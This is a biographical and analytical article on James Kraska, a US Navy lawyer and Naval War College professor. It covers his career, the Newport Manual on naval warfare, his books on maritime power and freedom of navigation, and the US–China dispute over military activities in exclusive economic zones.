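# James Kraska: career and writings of a Navy lawyer and scholar of the law of the sea

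## Legal education and service as a Navy lawyer to 2008

James Kraska is an American scholar of the law of the sea and a retired US Navy lawyer. He is the Charles H. Stockton Professor of International Maritime Law at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, and chairs its Stockton Center for International Law, a department of about a dozen legal scholars. The college's profile, *James Kraska, LL.M, S.J.D*, describes the Stockton chair as the first the college established. Harvard Law School lists him as a visiting professor for spring 2027 in *James C. Kraska*.

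Before becoming a professor, Kraska spent about fifteen years as a Navy lawyer in Japan, California and the Pentagon. Most of the public record of those years comes from a sixteen-page CV that he supplied himself. The CV is good evidence of his posts and dates, which a former employer could easily contradict, but much weaker evidence of his influence. It lists a title, place and years for each assignment and gives each negotiation one line, with no indication of what he argued for or whether anyone took his advice. Short biographies from hosts such as World Maritime University and the events company behind Defence IQ's *Dr. James Kraska* repeat the same posts in similar words. They probably draw on the same material, so they add little independent support.

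### The law that a Navy lawyer applies

A judge advocate is a military officer who serves as a lawyer for the armed forces. Some of the work resembles civilian practice, such as prosecuting and defending service members at courts-martial, the military's criminal trials. Judge advocates on an admiral's staff also do work with no civilian counterpart, advising on where ships may sail, whether a crew may board a suspicious vessel and what the force may lawfully attack.

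At sea those answers come from two bodies of law. The law of the sea sets out who may do what in which waters, mainly in peacetime. Its main text is the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). The law of naval warfare, part of the wider law of armed conflict, governs fighting at sea. In peacetime, a freighter on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that registered it. A foreign warship can board it only with that state's consent or on one of a few grounds, such as suspicion of piracy or statelessness. In a war between states, either side's warships can stop a neutral freighter, search it for contraband and capture it if it tries to run a blockade.

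UNCLOS divides the sea into zones by distance from the coast. The coastal state is sovereign in the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) out. Foreign ships still have a right of innocent passage, which lets them cross without asking as long as they keep moving and do nothing that threatens the coastal state's peace, good order or security. Submarines must travel on the surface and show their flag, aircraft have no right to fly over, and the coastal state can temporarily suspend passage in particular areas for security reasons. Some states, including China, also demand that warships get prior permission, but the United States rejects this requirement.

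The exclusive economic zone (EEZ) extends from the outer edge of the territorial sea to as far as 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state controls the fish, oil and other resources there, but foreign ships and aircraft have the same freedoms of navigation and overflight as on the high seas.

Transit passage covers international straits, the channels that connect one stretch of open sea with another. Ships and aircraft can go through in their normal way, including underwater for submarines, and the states on either shore cannot suspend the passage. As the lawyer Bernard Oxman recounts in the D.C. Bar's *Rights of Passage*, the Soviet Union proposed a conference in 1967 to raise the maximum breadth of the territorial sea from the customary 3 miles to 12. The United States was willing to accept this if the new rules expressly guaranteed free transit of straits, because a strait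 20 miles wide has a 14-mile corridor of high seas when each shore claims 3 miles but none when each claims 12.

*Eight National Security Myths* defends the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea on military grounds, and ranks transit passage and the freedoms in the exclusive economic zone as the convention's two most important benefits for American forces. The United States has never joined the convention, but it treats the navigation rules as customary law, binding on every country regardless of which treaties it has signed, and its Navy operates on that basis.

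### Degrees and a year at Woods Hole

Kraska graduated summa cum laude from Mississippi State University with a B.A. in 1989. His CV gives the same year for his master's degree in international studies, in the field of defense policy, from Claremont Graduate University. He earned his law degree, a J.D., at Indiana University in Bloomington in 1992. The CV also lists work as a law clerk at firms in Birmingham, Alabama, and Pensacola, Florida.

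He then spent 1992–93 at the Marine Policy Center of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, as a fellow of the Office of the Chief of Naval Research. There he studied how international law treats autonomous and expendable marine instruments, and he later published on the subject. *Authors*, a set of biographies on a website about UNCLOS, calls the fellowship "post-doctoral". He had no research doctorate at the time, so the word fits only if the J.D. counts as a doctorate. *James Kraska*, a profile from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, also counts it as one, crediting him with doctorates from Indiana and Virginia.

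His two Virginia degrees came much later. The Navy paid for his LL.M., a one-year master's degree in law, which he finished in 2005. Author's notes in his law review articles from the period support his CV on this. In *Global and Going Nowhere*, Kraska (2006) noted that he had written an early version at Virginia while "assigned there on active duty" to earn the degree, and thanked John Norton Moore for "generous mentoring". Moore had helped negotiate UNCLOS as US ambassador for the law of the sea negotiations under Presidents Nixon and Ford. The article, which has little to do with the sea, argues that liberal democracies are better than authoritarian governments at producing sustainable development, and that international programs had long assumed otherwise.

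Virginia awarded him an S.J.D., the research doctorate in law, in 2009. His dissertation, "Maritime Power and the Law of the Sea", shares its title with a book he published in 2011.

### From courts-martial to the Joint Staff

Kraska's first naval post was as a criminal trial litigator at the Naval Legal Service Office in Yokosuka, Japan, from 1993 to 1996. He litigated courts-martial, according to *James Kraska*, an older entry in the wiki encyclopedia Citizendium. Neither account makes clear whether he prosecuted, defended or did both. In his last year there he also taught business law and international law for the University of Maryland in Tokyo.

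From 1996 to 1999 he was an international law attorney for Joint Interagency Task Force West in Alameda, California, which handled counterdrug intelligence and operations in Asia for the Defense Department. Suspected drug smuggling does not entitle a warship to board a foreign vessel without its flag state's consent, so operations depend heavily on where a suspect ship is registered and how quickly that government responds. Under American law, the armed forces can look for smugglers and track them, but they generally have to leave searches and arrests to the Coast Guard or the police. A lawyer for such a task force has to make sure each agency stays within its legal role.

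He returned to Japan in 1999 as legal adviser to the expeditionary force of the Seventh Fleet, the US fleet in the western Pacific, and stayed in Okinawa until 2001. An expeditionary force lands Marines from the sea and passes through straits and island chains on the way. UNCLOS has a separate right of passage through the waters of archipelagic countries such as Indonesia. The force's lawyer needs the peacetime rules of navigation on most days and the law of armed conflict if the Marines have to fight. The lawyer also needs to know the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when the force may shoot.

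Kraska then held four Pentagon posts. From 2001 to 2002 he was an international law attorney for the Judge Advocate General, the Navy's senior uniformed lawyer. From 2002 to 2004 he was deputy legal adviser for plans, policy and operations on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer. After the year at Virginia he joined the Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and covers all the services. He was its oceans law and policy adviser from 2005 to 2007 and director of its International Negotiations Division from 2007 to 2008.

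Other records broadly support that sequence. The author's note to Kraska (2005), in *Averting Nuclear Terrorism*, places him in the Joint Staff's directorate for strategic plans and policy. The *Authors* biography, written while he was still a commander there, lists the oceans and negotiations jobs as simultaneous, whereas the CV lists them as consecutive. Perhaps he kept the oceans work when he took over the division.

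The oceans post put Kraska near the last serious push of the Bush years to bring the United States into UNCLOS. *The United States and the Law of the Sea Convention* describes a "24-star" letter in which the Joint Chiefs urged the Senate to approve the treaty, and supporting testimony from the deputy secretaries of State and Defense in September 2007. *Senate Hearing 110-592* also includes a letter from the Joint Chiefs. Kraska might well have helped draft the chiefs' letter, though this is a guess based on his job title. In 2007 he made a similar case under his own name in *The Law of the Sea Convention*, an article arguing that security interests had shaped the treaty's final text and that common rules help allied navies operate together. The full Senate never voted on the treaty.

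### The negotiations

The earliest negotiations on Kraska's list are "International Criminal Court Agreements" with several states, from 2002 to 2004. The entry names no countries, but it almost certainly refers to a U.S. campaign to keep Americans from being surrendered to the court, which opened in July 2002. The court can try people for war crimes committed on a member state's territory even if their own country has not joined. The United States has not joined but has troops in many member states, so it asked governments one by one to promise not to hand Americans over. It relied on Article 98(2) of the court's founding treaty, which bars the court from requesting a surrender that would make a state break certain international agreements. The European Union objected that the article protected only people whom one country officially sends to another, such as soldiers under a basing agreement,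 and that a promise covering every American would undercut the court.

Kraska lists the Proliferation Security Initiative as part of his work from 2005 to 2008, and his published analysis of it survives. President Bush launched the initiative in Poland in May 2003 to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The best-known boarding came earlier, in December 2002, when Spanish and American forces seized the *So San*, a stateless ship about 600 miles off Yemen, and found parts for North Korean Scud missiles. Yemen still received the missiles because no rule of international law forbade the sale.

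Kraska thought the boarding of the *So San* had given people the wrong idea of the Proliferation Security Initiative. He wrote in 2005 that boardings at sea were a small part of interdiction, and that interdiction was a small part of the initiative. He described the initiative as a process with no treaty organization, in which fifteen core states and more than forty others shared intelligence, rehearsed and tightened their own laws. They gained no new legal powers, so flag-state consent remained the central problem and lawyers had plenty to negotiate. Although he lists the initiative among his major negotiations, he ranked it below cooperative threat reduction, the programs that secure or destroy nuclear material where it is kept, because these can keep weapons from ever entering transit. He published this assessment with the usual notice that the views were his own.

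The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, meets in London, and Kraska lists work there for the same years. Two disputes of the period show why a navy would send a lawyer. In October 2005, an IMO conference made it a crime to carry weapons of mass destruction by sea and set up a procedure for asking a flag state's permission to board a ship, which gave the aims of the Proliferation Security Initiative a basis in treaty law. The other dispute concerned the Torres Strait, between Australia and Papua New Guinea. After an IMO committee gave the strait special environmental protection in 2005, Australia required passing ships to take on a pilot. The United States, concerned about the precedent for other straits, protested that a coastal state cannot attach such a condition to transit passage. Kraska later published on both subjects, so he may have worked on them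 at the IMO, but his entry for the organization mentions neither.

The last item is the "Strategic Arms Reduction Talks" in Geneva in 2007–08. The first START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads each under its counting rules, was due to expire in December 2009, along with its inspections and data exchanges. Russia wanted another binding treaty with limits on missiles and bombers as well as warheads, while the Bush administration preferred something looser. The two countries settled the matter in 2010 with New START, after Kraska had left the Pentagon. Nothing beyond the CV shows what he did in Geneva.

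### Traces of his part in policy

In 2008 Kraska published a chapter titled "Developing Piracy Policy for the National Strategy for Maritime Security". The government had issued the *National Strategy for Maritime Security*, which treats piracy as one of several threats at sea, in September 2005, and a separate policy on repressing piracy in June 2007. Kraska was serving on the Joint Staff at both times. The government's later plan for Somalia, *Countering Piracy Off The Horn of Africa Partnership Action Plan*, puts the piracy policy into effect. The chapter makes it likely that Kraska was involved in the policy, but it is his own account and does not establish how much of the policy was his.

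Citizendium describes Kraska as the principal Pentagon contributor to National Security Presidential Directive 66, the Bush administration's Arctic policy, and says he represented the armed forces at the National Security Council, but it gives no source for either claim. His role in the directive is plausible, since he published an article in 2007 on the legal status of the Northwest Passage through Canada's Arctic islands. The directive treats the route as an international strait, open to transit passage, while Canada considers it internal waters. But President Bush signed the directive in January 2009, after Kraska had moved to Newport, and such documents pass through many offices before they reach a president.

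## Chairs, teaching and editing at the Naval War College and Harvard

Kraska joined the Naval War College in Newport in 2008 as a military professor of international law, while still serving in the Navy. The college, founded in 1884, teaches senior officers and officials from around the world. International law was one of three subjects in its original charter, according to the history published by its law journal, *International Law Studies*.

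The law department belongs to the college's research arm, the Center for Naval Warfare Studies. Besides teaching, its professors advise the fleet, provide legal support for wargames and review the Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations. The college's page *Stockton Center for International Law* also describes two annual conferences. One, on oceans law and policy, came from the University of Virginia, where Kraska earned his doctorate.

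In April 2014 the college renamed the department the Stockton Center for the Study of International Law, a name it has since shortened. According to its announcement, *NWC announces* (2014), the college wanted the name to give students and staff a sense of heritage. Rear Admiral Charles H. Stockton, president of the college from 1898 to 1900, was the Navy's first uniformed expert in international law and wrote its first code of the law of naval warfare.

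### Two professorships and a headship

The Stockton chair, which is older than the Stockton Center, began as a chair of international law that the college established in July 1951. The Secretary of the Navy named it after Stockton in October 1967. According to the college's history of the chair, an American or foreign scholar normally held it for one academic year. Hans Kelsen, the legal theorist who wrote Austria's 1920 constitution, held it in 1953, and Howard Levie held it in 1971.

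The college also has a chair in the law of armed conflict named for Howard S. Levie. According to the University of Exeter's *Professor Michael Schmitt named the Howard S. Levie Professor of Law*, Levie was an Army colonel and judge advocate who became the main drafter of the Korean War armistice and later a professor at Saint Louis University.

Kraska chairs his department and holds the Stockton chair, two jobs that used to be separate. The front matter of Carsten (2008), *International Law and Military Operations*, lists Dennis Mandsager as chairman of the department and Michael Schmitt as holder of the Stockton chair. The college appears to have combined the two jobs in 2014. Kraska's CV dates his Stockton professorship from 2018 but gives no starting date for the headship, which most likely also began that year. He still held both positions in June 2026, so the Stockton chair, which visiting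 scholars once held for a year, has become a permanent post in his case.

### From military professor to civilian professor

Kraska was a military professor until 2013. The author biography for a 2022 book, reproduced by the bookseller BiggerBooks, describes him as a retired Navy commander, a rank equal to lieutenant colonel in the Army. His CV gives no retirement date, but his military posts end in 2013, twenty years after the first, and American officers usually qualify for a pension after twenty years.

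He spent 2013–14 at Duke University's marine laboratory in Beaufort, North Carolina, as the Mary Derrickson McCurdy Visiting Scholar. He taught courses on the law of the sea, deep seabed mining, and the ecology and law of the South China Sea, the last of which met in Singapore and Malaysia. The year seems to have widened his interests, since in 2015 and 2016 he published with co-authors on shark conservation, the electronic tagging of migratory sea animals, and the organisms that ships carry on their hulls.

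He returned to Newport in 2014 as a civilian full professor and received tenure in 2017. The CV lists him as the Levie Professor from 2014 to 2017, but a biography in *The National Interest* gives the dates as 2008 to 2013.

The later dates have better support. The Federalist Society mentions Duke as a previous post and identifies him as Levie Professor in the Stockton Center, a name that did not exist before April 2014, so he must have held the chair after his year at Duke. An earlier term is still possible. The dates in *The National Interest* exactly match his years as a military professor, so either its biography gives the wrong dates for the chair or he held it twice and left the first term off his CV. He had given it up by about 2018, when Schmitt became Levie Professor.

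### Editing *International Law Studies*

The department's journal goes back to a collection of "situations" that Stockton developed from his lectures and published in 1895. Its claim to be the oldest international law periodical in the United States rests on that collection. The journal covers the law of the sea, the use of force, the law of armed conflict, and the law of airspace, outer space and cyberspace. It is free to read online.

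It publishes scholarly articles of 8,000 to 20,000 words, commentaries of 4,000 to 6,000 words on recent developments (still called "Situations"), and important legal documents. Most authors write by invitation. According to the journal's *Submission Guidelines*, invitations often follow workshops that the Stockton Center holds for senior scholars and practitioners. Other authors can submit a finished manuscript in the hope of an invitation. Senior specialists review each article and a staff of international lawyers edits it, whereas at most American law reviews students choose and edit the articles.

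This system lets the journal respond quickly to events and attract authors with government experience. It also gives the center a lot of control over who takes part, since the same department organizes the workshops, issues the invitations and publishes the results. Much of Kraska's recent work has appeared in the journal, including two reference manuals and most of the opening chapters of a special issue on the war with Iran. Peer review offers some protection, but an article in a journal that Kraska helps run is weaker evidence of outside approval than one in a journal where he has no role.

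Sources differ on his exact role. His CV lists him as General Editor since 2012, and his biography at Just Security, a website on law and national security, uses the same title. The University of Reading, where he is a visiting professor, calls him Editor-in-Chief, but the Naval War College's own page gives that title to James Crisfield.

Before 2012 the volumes were themed books with their own editors. *Previous "Blue Books"*, a list of earlier volumes, names Michael Carsten as editor of volume 84, Schmitt of 85, Raul "Pete" Pedrozo of 86, and Pedrozo and Daria Wollschlaeger of 87. Kraska edited none of these, which is consistent with him starting in 2012.

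While Kraska has been General Editor, at least two other people have been Editor-in-Chief. Sean Fahey, a Coast Guard commander who taught at the center, called himself Editor-in-Chief in an interview with DeBoer (2017), *Arctic Security and Legal Issues in the 21st Century*, and Lawfare's *Sean Fahey* gives him the same title. Crisfield holds the position now. Most likely, the journal has both a general editor, who oversees the series, and an editor-in-chief, who manages each issue. If so, the CV is right and Reading's profile mixes up the two jobs.

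### The Newport Manual

The best-known product of the center under Kraska is *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, a guide to the rules of war at sea. The first edition appeared in 2023 as volume 101 of the journal. Its nine authors, including Kraska and Pedrozo, came from Australia, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Kraska made the case for it that June in *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare Facilitates Interoperability*, an article for Just Security. The rules are scattered across treaties, custom, scholarly books and national military manuals, and each national manual gives only one country's position. If the United States fought alongside Japan or its NATO allies, their commanders would need to know where their rules differed, because one navy might consider itself free to attack a target that another had to leave alone. The Newport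 Manual therefore records disagreements among the major maritime powers instead of imposing a single rule.

Experts brought together by an institute in San Remo, Italy, had already written a multinational guide, the 1994 *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*. Kraska taught at the institute from 2003 to 2008 and said that generations of officers, himself included, had learned from the manual. But he thought it reflected a time when naval war seemed remote. In 1994 he was a legal adviser at a joint exercise with the Russians near Vladivostok, and he recalled that only one Russian warship there could get underway.

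Kraska objected on legal grounds that the San Remo Manual mixed peacetime law into the law of war. The manual called on warships fighting in a neutral country's exclusive economic zone to show "due regard" for that country's rights, including its fisheries. Kraska argued that the law of naval warfare is specialized law and overrides the peacetime rules wherever the two conflict. One reply is that the neutral country is not at war, and it is not obvious why it should lose its peacetime rights because two other states are fighting.

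He also pointed out that the San Remo Manual does not cover the status of unmanned ships. UNCLOS requires a warship to have an officer in command and a crew under military discipline, and in wartime only warships may stop and capture merchant vessels. The Newport Manual states that unmanned warships have the same immunity from foreign jurisdiction, navigation rights and wartime rights as other warships. The second edition adds that a vessel operating independently of human decisions can still have a commander and crew, who may be on another ship or ashore. It classifies the explosive drone boats that Russia and Ukraine use against each other as weapons, not warships.

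### The second edition

The center held a one-day workshop on the manual with about forty people in May 2024 and published a second edition in 2025 as volume 105. Four of the original authors edited it: Kraska, Pedrozo, David Letts and Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg. Letts wrote in Lawfire's *David Letts on the "Updated Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare"* (2025) that the second edition contained no major doctrinal changes. Kraska agreed in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), but said that a few revisions materially changed the manual's interpretation of the law.

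The two manuals differ on blockade, for example. Under the San Remo Manual, a blockading power must let food through, subject to inspection, if civilians in the blockaded territory do not have enough. The Newport editors found no such duty in customary law. They concluded that, at most, the blockading power may not arbitrarily refuse a qualified humanitarian organization's request to deliver relief.

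The editors also considered the explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022. They concluded that if Ukraine was responsible, the pipelines were lawful targets because they helped sustain Russia's war effort. Their conclusion relies on the view, which the United States holds and many of its allies reject, that a belligerent may attack economic assets that pay for the enemy's war even if they contribute nothing directly to the fighting. In 2023, Kraska had listed this question as one on which states reasonably disagree.

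Such passages suggest that the manual does more than restate existing law. Customary law comes from what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it, so anyone who restates it has to decide which states' conduct counts. Kraska wrote that any bias in the manual was toward "the actual practice of major maritime powers". That is a sensible choice for a coalition of navies, but it gives less weight to countries with small navies and large merchant fleets, whose ships are more likely to be stopped by a blockade or searched.

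Other scholars have noticed the difference in outlook. A study of the same title as the manual, listed by Istanbul University, traces the Newport project partly to doubts about whether state practice sufficiently supported some San Remo rules. It treats the Newport manual as an alternative to San Remo, not an authorized revision. In *The Newport Manual*, a journal review, Fink (2025) considers the San Remo Manual partly outdated but still authoritative.

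### The Annotated Supplement and the standing of manuals

The Navy's own manual is the *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, which the Marine Corps and Coast Guard also use. It sets out the official American position on questions that commanders face in peace and war. The Stockton Center is its "primary review authority", responsible for keeping the text current. Reading's profile credits Kraska with directing the handbook, which presumably refers to this work.

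*Annotated supplement to the Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (Kraska, Pedrozo and Schmitt, 2024) provides the sources and commentary behind the handbook's rules. It fills volume 102 of *International Law Studies*.

States make international law through treaties and custom, so none of these books is itself law. The handbook matters legally because it is evidence of what one powerful state believes the law to be, and American officers use it as guidance. The Newport Manual and the Annotated Supplement rank lower. The Newport authors wrote in a personal capacity, and the journal's standard notice disclaims any government endorsement of what it publishes. The Statute of the International Court of Justice lets judges consult the writings of leading scholars as a secondary means of determining the law, and a manual by recognized experts can qualify. Its influence depends on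 whether governments, courts and military lawyers find it persuasive.

There is some evidence that navies are using the Newport Manual. By June 2025 readers had downloaded it more than 11,800 times, according to Kraska. Japan's naval staff college had translated it into Japanese, and the Korean Naval War College into Korean. The translations are stronger evidence than the downloads, because each navy had to decide that the manual was worth translating.

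The center also teaches from the manual. In May 2026 it held its second Law of Naval Warfare Academy in Lisbon, with two NATO centers of excellence. About 140 officers, officials, academics and legal advisers attended the three-day course, including some from Portugal, Brazil and Japan. They worked through fictional scenarios in small groups, using the Newport Manual as one of their main references. The program covered threats to submarine cables and problems at maritime chokepoints.

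Commander Elizabeth Hutton of the Coast Guard led the planning, while Kraska supervised her and taught. In the college's report, *Stockton Center for International Law Hosts International Naval Warfare Workshop in Portugal*, he said the aim was to "synchronize our understanding" of the law with friends and allies. A course like this can spread the manual's reading of the law among the people who will advise commanders in a war, though their attendance does not commit their governments to that reading.

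### Harvard and other teaching

Kraska has been a visiting professor at Harvard Law School since 2017 and also holds the title of John Harvey Gregory Lecturer on World Organization. He teaches International Law of the Sea, which his CV lists for the fall of 2017 and 2018 and every spring from 2020 to 2024, with more than ninety students each time. At that rate he would have taught over six hundred Harvard students by 2024, probably more than most specialists in the subject teach outside a military college. His visiting appointment continues into 2027.

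His other visiting posts have been shorter. He taught maritime security law at the University of Maine in the fall of 2012, before he left the Navy, and international law to master's students at the University of the Philippines in the fall of 2019. From 2017 to 2020 he was a distinguished visiting professor at Gujarat National Law University in India, where he has also taught at a maritime law academy. His CV gives both 2013 and 2016 as the year he began teaching at the academy. The visiting professorship at Reading, in England, may be more recent than the CV, which dates from about 2024 and does not list it.

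He is also Editor-in-Chief of the three volumes on international maritime law (6C, 6D and 6E) in *Benedict on Admiralty*, a multivolume treatise for maritime lawyers. The CV dates this role from 2018, but the college's profile lists it under 2021.

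## Books on the law of the sea and naval warfare

Apart from the Newport manuals, Kraska has written five books. He wrote *Maritime Power and the Law of the Sea* and *Contemporary Maritime Piracy*, both from 2011, on his own. Raul Pedrozo, a fellow Navy lawyer who later took over the Levie chair, co-wrote *International Maritime Security Law* (2013), *The Free Sea* (2018) and *Disruptive Technology and the Law of Naval Warfare* (2022) with him. Kraska has also edited half a dozen collections of essays by other scholars. He need not agree with the essays he edits, so the books he wrote are the better guide to his views.

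### *Maritime Power* and the case for resisting coastal claims

*Maritime Power and the Law of the Sea* is about the US Navy's ability to operate near foreign coasts. A navy that wants to influence events on land usually has to come within 200 nautical miles of the coast to put troops ashore, launch aircraft or listen to radio traffic. That generally puts it inside another country's exclusive economic zone (EEZ). These zones make up more than a third of the ocean, and all the major sea lanes pass through them (Dutton 2010, *Military Activities in the EEZ*).

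Kraska argues that this access is shrinking. *Maritime Power and the Law of the Sea*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the book, describes both the conduct of coastal states and the law as moving toward tighter limits on navies close to shore. The change happens through customary law. A coastal state announces, for example, that foreign warships need its permission to hold exercises in its EEZ. If other governments comply or stay silent, that becomes evidence that they accept the rule, and other coastal states copy it. Although one such claim makes little difference, dozens could turn the EEZ into something like a territorial sea 200 miles wide.

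Kraska sorts maritime claims by their practical effect on shared waters, because a pollution rule and a security rule can both keep a warship out. In his 2007 article *The Law of the Sea Convention*, he had already described China's legal claims as a form of sea denial, the strategy by which a weaker navy keeps a stronger one at a distance, traditionally with mines. He saw Iran doing the same by demanding advance consent before foreign warships crossed its territorial sea and prohibiting foreign military activities in its exclusive economic zone.

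As a remedy, he proposes that the United States protest excessive claims, help interpret the rules from inside UNCLOS, and keep sailing where the law allows. Under the Freedom of Navigation program, which began in 1979, American ships and aircraft deliberately pass through or over waters that a coastal state has wrongly tried to restrict, so that nobody can later say the United States acquiesced. In its early years the program made thirty to forty challenges a year to the claims of about 35 countries. By 2005, according to *The Law of the Sea Convention*, the Defense Department reported challenging only six.

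Those figures complicate the book's warning that coastal control is growing. In 2007 Kraska attributed the decline to the Navy having fewer ships to spare and to UNCLOS, which had led many countries to drop excessive claims. He counted 144 states with a territorial sea of 12 miles or less. Coastal control could still be growing if states have stopped claiming very wide territorial seas but now claim more power over what foreigners do inside the EEZ. The trend would then be less one-sided than the book suggests, though it would still matter to a navy that operates mostly in EEZs.

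In *Book Review*, written for the Australian Army's research center, Casey called the book accessible and engaging, and singled out the chapter explaining the different zones under UNCLOS. She thought the combination of law with geography and military strategy kept it from being dry. She also observed that the book takes an American standpoint. It gives the EEZ that Australia draws around its Antarctic territory as one example of an excessive, though fairly harmless, claim. Even so, she found many of the conclusions useful for Australia, including the call for government agencies to coordinate their oceans policy.

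The book won the Alfred Thayer Mahan Award for Literary Achievement from the Navy League, a civilian association that supports the American sea services. Kraska dates the award to 2011 in his CV, while Casey gives 2010. The later date fits better because the book was published in 2011. The prize shows that the book pleased the naval community, whose interests it defends, but is weaker evidence of whether specialists in the law of the sea accepted the argument.

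### The *Impeccable* incident

In March 2009 the USNS *Impeccable*, an unarmed Navy surveillance ship, was working about 75 nautical miles south of China's Hainan Island, which has a submarine base. According to *The Legality of Foreign Military Activities in the Exclusive Economic Zone*, the ship was mapping the seabed and tracking submarines. Five Chinese vessels surrounded it and ordered it to leave. Two came within eight meters, and the *Impeccable* had to maneuver to avoid a collision. It withdrew, then returned the next day escorted by a guided-missile destroyer.

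Both sides agreed that the ship was outside China's territorial sea and inside its EEZ, but they disagreed about what a foreign navy may do there. Article 56 of UNCLOS gives the coastal state rights over resources and jurisdiction over artificial islands, marine scientific research and environmental protection, but does not list security among them. Article 58 preserves other states' freedom of navigation and overflight, along with other lawful uses of the sea related to them. American lawyers argue that navies have always gathered intelligence on the high seas, so they can do it in an EEZ without asking. On this view, China had no right to order the *Impeccable* away, and Chinese vessels broke the law by maneuvering dangerously around it.

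On March 16, in *The Legal War behind the Impeccable Incident*, Kraska (2009) treated the incident as part of a campaign. He argued that because China's navy was still weak on the open ocean, Beijing was promoting a view of the law that made the American presence in the region look illegitimate.

That July, fifty American and Chinese officials, officers and scholars met in Newport to discuss military activities in the EEZ. In his chapter of the resulting volume, Kraska argued that a coastal state has little power to enforce environmental rules in its EEZ and none over warships, which have complete immunity. He added that American courts had examined naval sonar thoroughly and found no documented harm to marine mammals under American jurisdiction in forty years. The limit to American jurisdiction excludes a mass stranding of whales in the Bahamas in 2000. The Navy and the Commerce Department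 concluded in 2001 that Navy sonar was the most plausible cause of that stranding.

### China's case and the American answer

The Chinese scholars at Newport also based their arguments on UNCLOS. The treaty gives coastal states jurisdiction over marine scientific research in the EEZ but never defines the term. Wu Jilu concluded from the negotiating history that it covers all research there, including military and hydrographic surveys. A survey ship takes the same measurements whether the data go to a university or a submarine fleet, and the coastal state cannot tell which by watching the ship. Chinese law accordingly requires foreigners to get approval for such research.

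Yu Zhirong argued that freedom of navigation allows ships to pass through but not to conduct operations. UNCLOS also reserves the seas for peaceful purposes, and in Yu's view collecting intelligence against the coastal state is not peaceful. He accepted that China could not enforce its laws directly against an American naval vessel. But he thought that sonar could count as pollution, that the United States should have to prove it harmless, and that a state can be responsible for damage even when its ship is immune.

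China shares this position with Brazil, India and Malaysia, which have declared that foreign navies need consent for exercises in their EEZs. Their argument also has some force as a matter of fairness, because the American rule benefits the few countries that can afford to send surveillance ships across an ocean, while the countries under observation bear the risk. UNCLOS requires foreign states to have "due regard" for the coastal state's rights, and it leaves some rights in the EEZ unassigned, to be settled case by case according to equity.

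In reply, Pedrozo wrote at Newport that the EEZ exists only to give coastal states control of resources, and that any military activity lawful on the high seas is lawful there. Kraska (2012), in *Using UNCLOS as a Force Multiplier for American Power*, also relied on the negotiating record. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Japan had worked together to protect navigation, and he thought both the plain text and the record supported their reading. Another difficulty with the peaceful-purposes argument is that the same clause applies to the high seas, so if it prohibited surveillance in an EEZ, it would prohibit it everywhere, including by China. The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command accuses China of a double standard, because Chinese ships collect data in other countries' EEZs while China restricts foreigners in its own.

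The American position seems stronger on surveillance than on surveys. In a 2009 piece for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Sam Bateman accepted that military surveys and scientific research sometimes use the same methods, but noted that only the military uses the survey data. He also distinguished the *Impeccable* from the USNS *Bowditch*, another ship that Chinese patrols had harassed. Listening for submarines is hard to describe as science, but mapping the seabed is closer to it, so the lack of a definition supports Wu's argument more there.

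Dutton, Kraska's colleague at the college, saw a clash between China's wish to control its nearby seas and America's wish to move freely through them. The two sides had chosen to pursue it through legal argument, but he doubted that legal interpretation was the real issue. He warned that Americans would increase the tension if they simply stood on principle. Another contributor, Alan Wachman, suggested that each side could keep its legal claim but refrain from using it fully. Kraska would resist this because, under his theory of custom, a right that nobody exercises is easier to deny. But he had conceded in 2007 that the Navy cannot outnumber its opponents everywhere at once, and that the risks of a challenge can outweigh the benefits.

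### *The Free Sea*

Kraska and Pedrozo place the dispute with China in a longer history in *The Free Sea: The American Fight for Freedom of Navigation*. They start with the undeclared naval war with France in 1798–1800 and continue through the Barbary pirates, the War of 1812 and the two world wars. Most of the later chapters cover one confrontation each, such as North Korea's capture of the intelligence ship USS *Pueblo* in 1968 or the attacks on tankers during the Iran–Iraq War. The last chapter is about China since 2001.

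These episodes support the argument of *Maritime Power* with the historical claim that the United States has repeatedly had to defend navigation, and has done best when it combined force, law and diplomacy. The most hopeful episode took place in the Black Sea. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships exercising innocent passage through Soviet territorial waters. The next year the two governments agreed at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on a common interpretation of the rules. Eram Mahtab's *Book Review* for the National Maritime Foundation reports that the authors offer this agreement as a model for the South and East China Seas.

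The comparison between Moscow and China is imperfect. Kraska explained in 2012 that Moscow wanted free navigation because its fleets in the Baltic, the Black Sea, the Barents Sea and the Pacific all had to pass through straits to reach the open ocean. China's growing navy may come to want the same freedom far from home. But China also claims islands and most of the waters in the South China Sea, and an agreement about how warships may pass would not settle who owns them.

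Reviewers liked the later chapters best. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Free Sea* (2018), the historian James Risk praised the book for treating the Gulf of Tonkin incident as a dispute over navigation and not only as the start of a larger war in Vietnam. He thought the first three chapters mostly summarized existing work. His main complaint was the hundred-year gap between the War of 1812 and the First World War. The book omits the Monroe Doctrine and Britain's 1849 repeal of the Navigation Acts, which had restricted foreign trade with its empire. Risk also found many of the sources dated and the military acronyms excessive, but he judged the book well researched and well argued.

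The gap weakens the historical claim more than Risk suggested. If the United States went a century without a major fight over navigation, readers need to know why. Britain's navy may have kept the seas open for everyone, in which case the book's story is partly about what happens when one power dominates the ocean.

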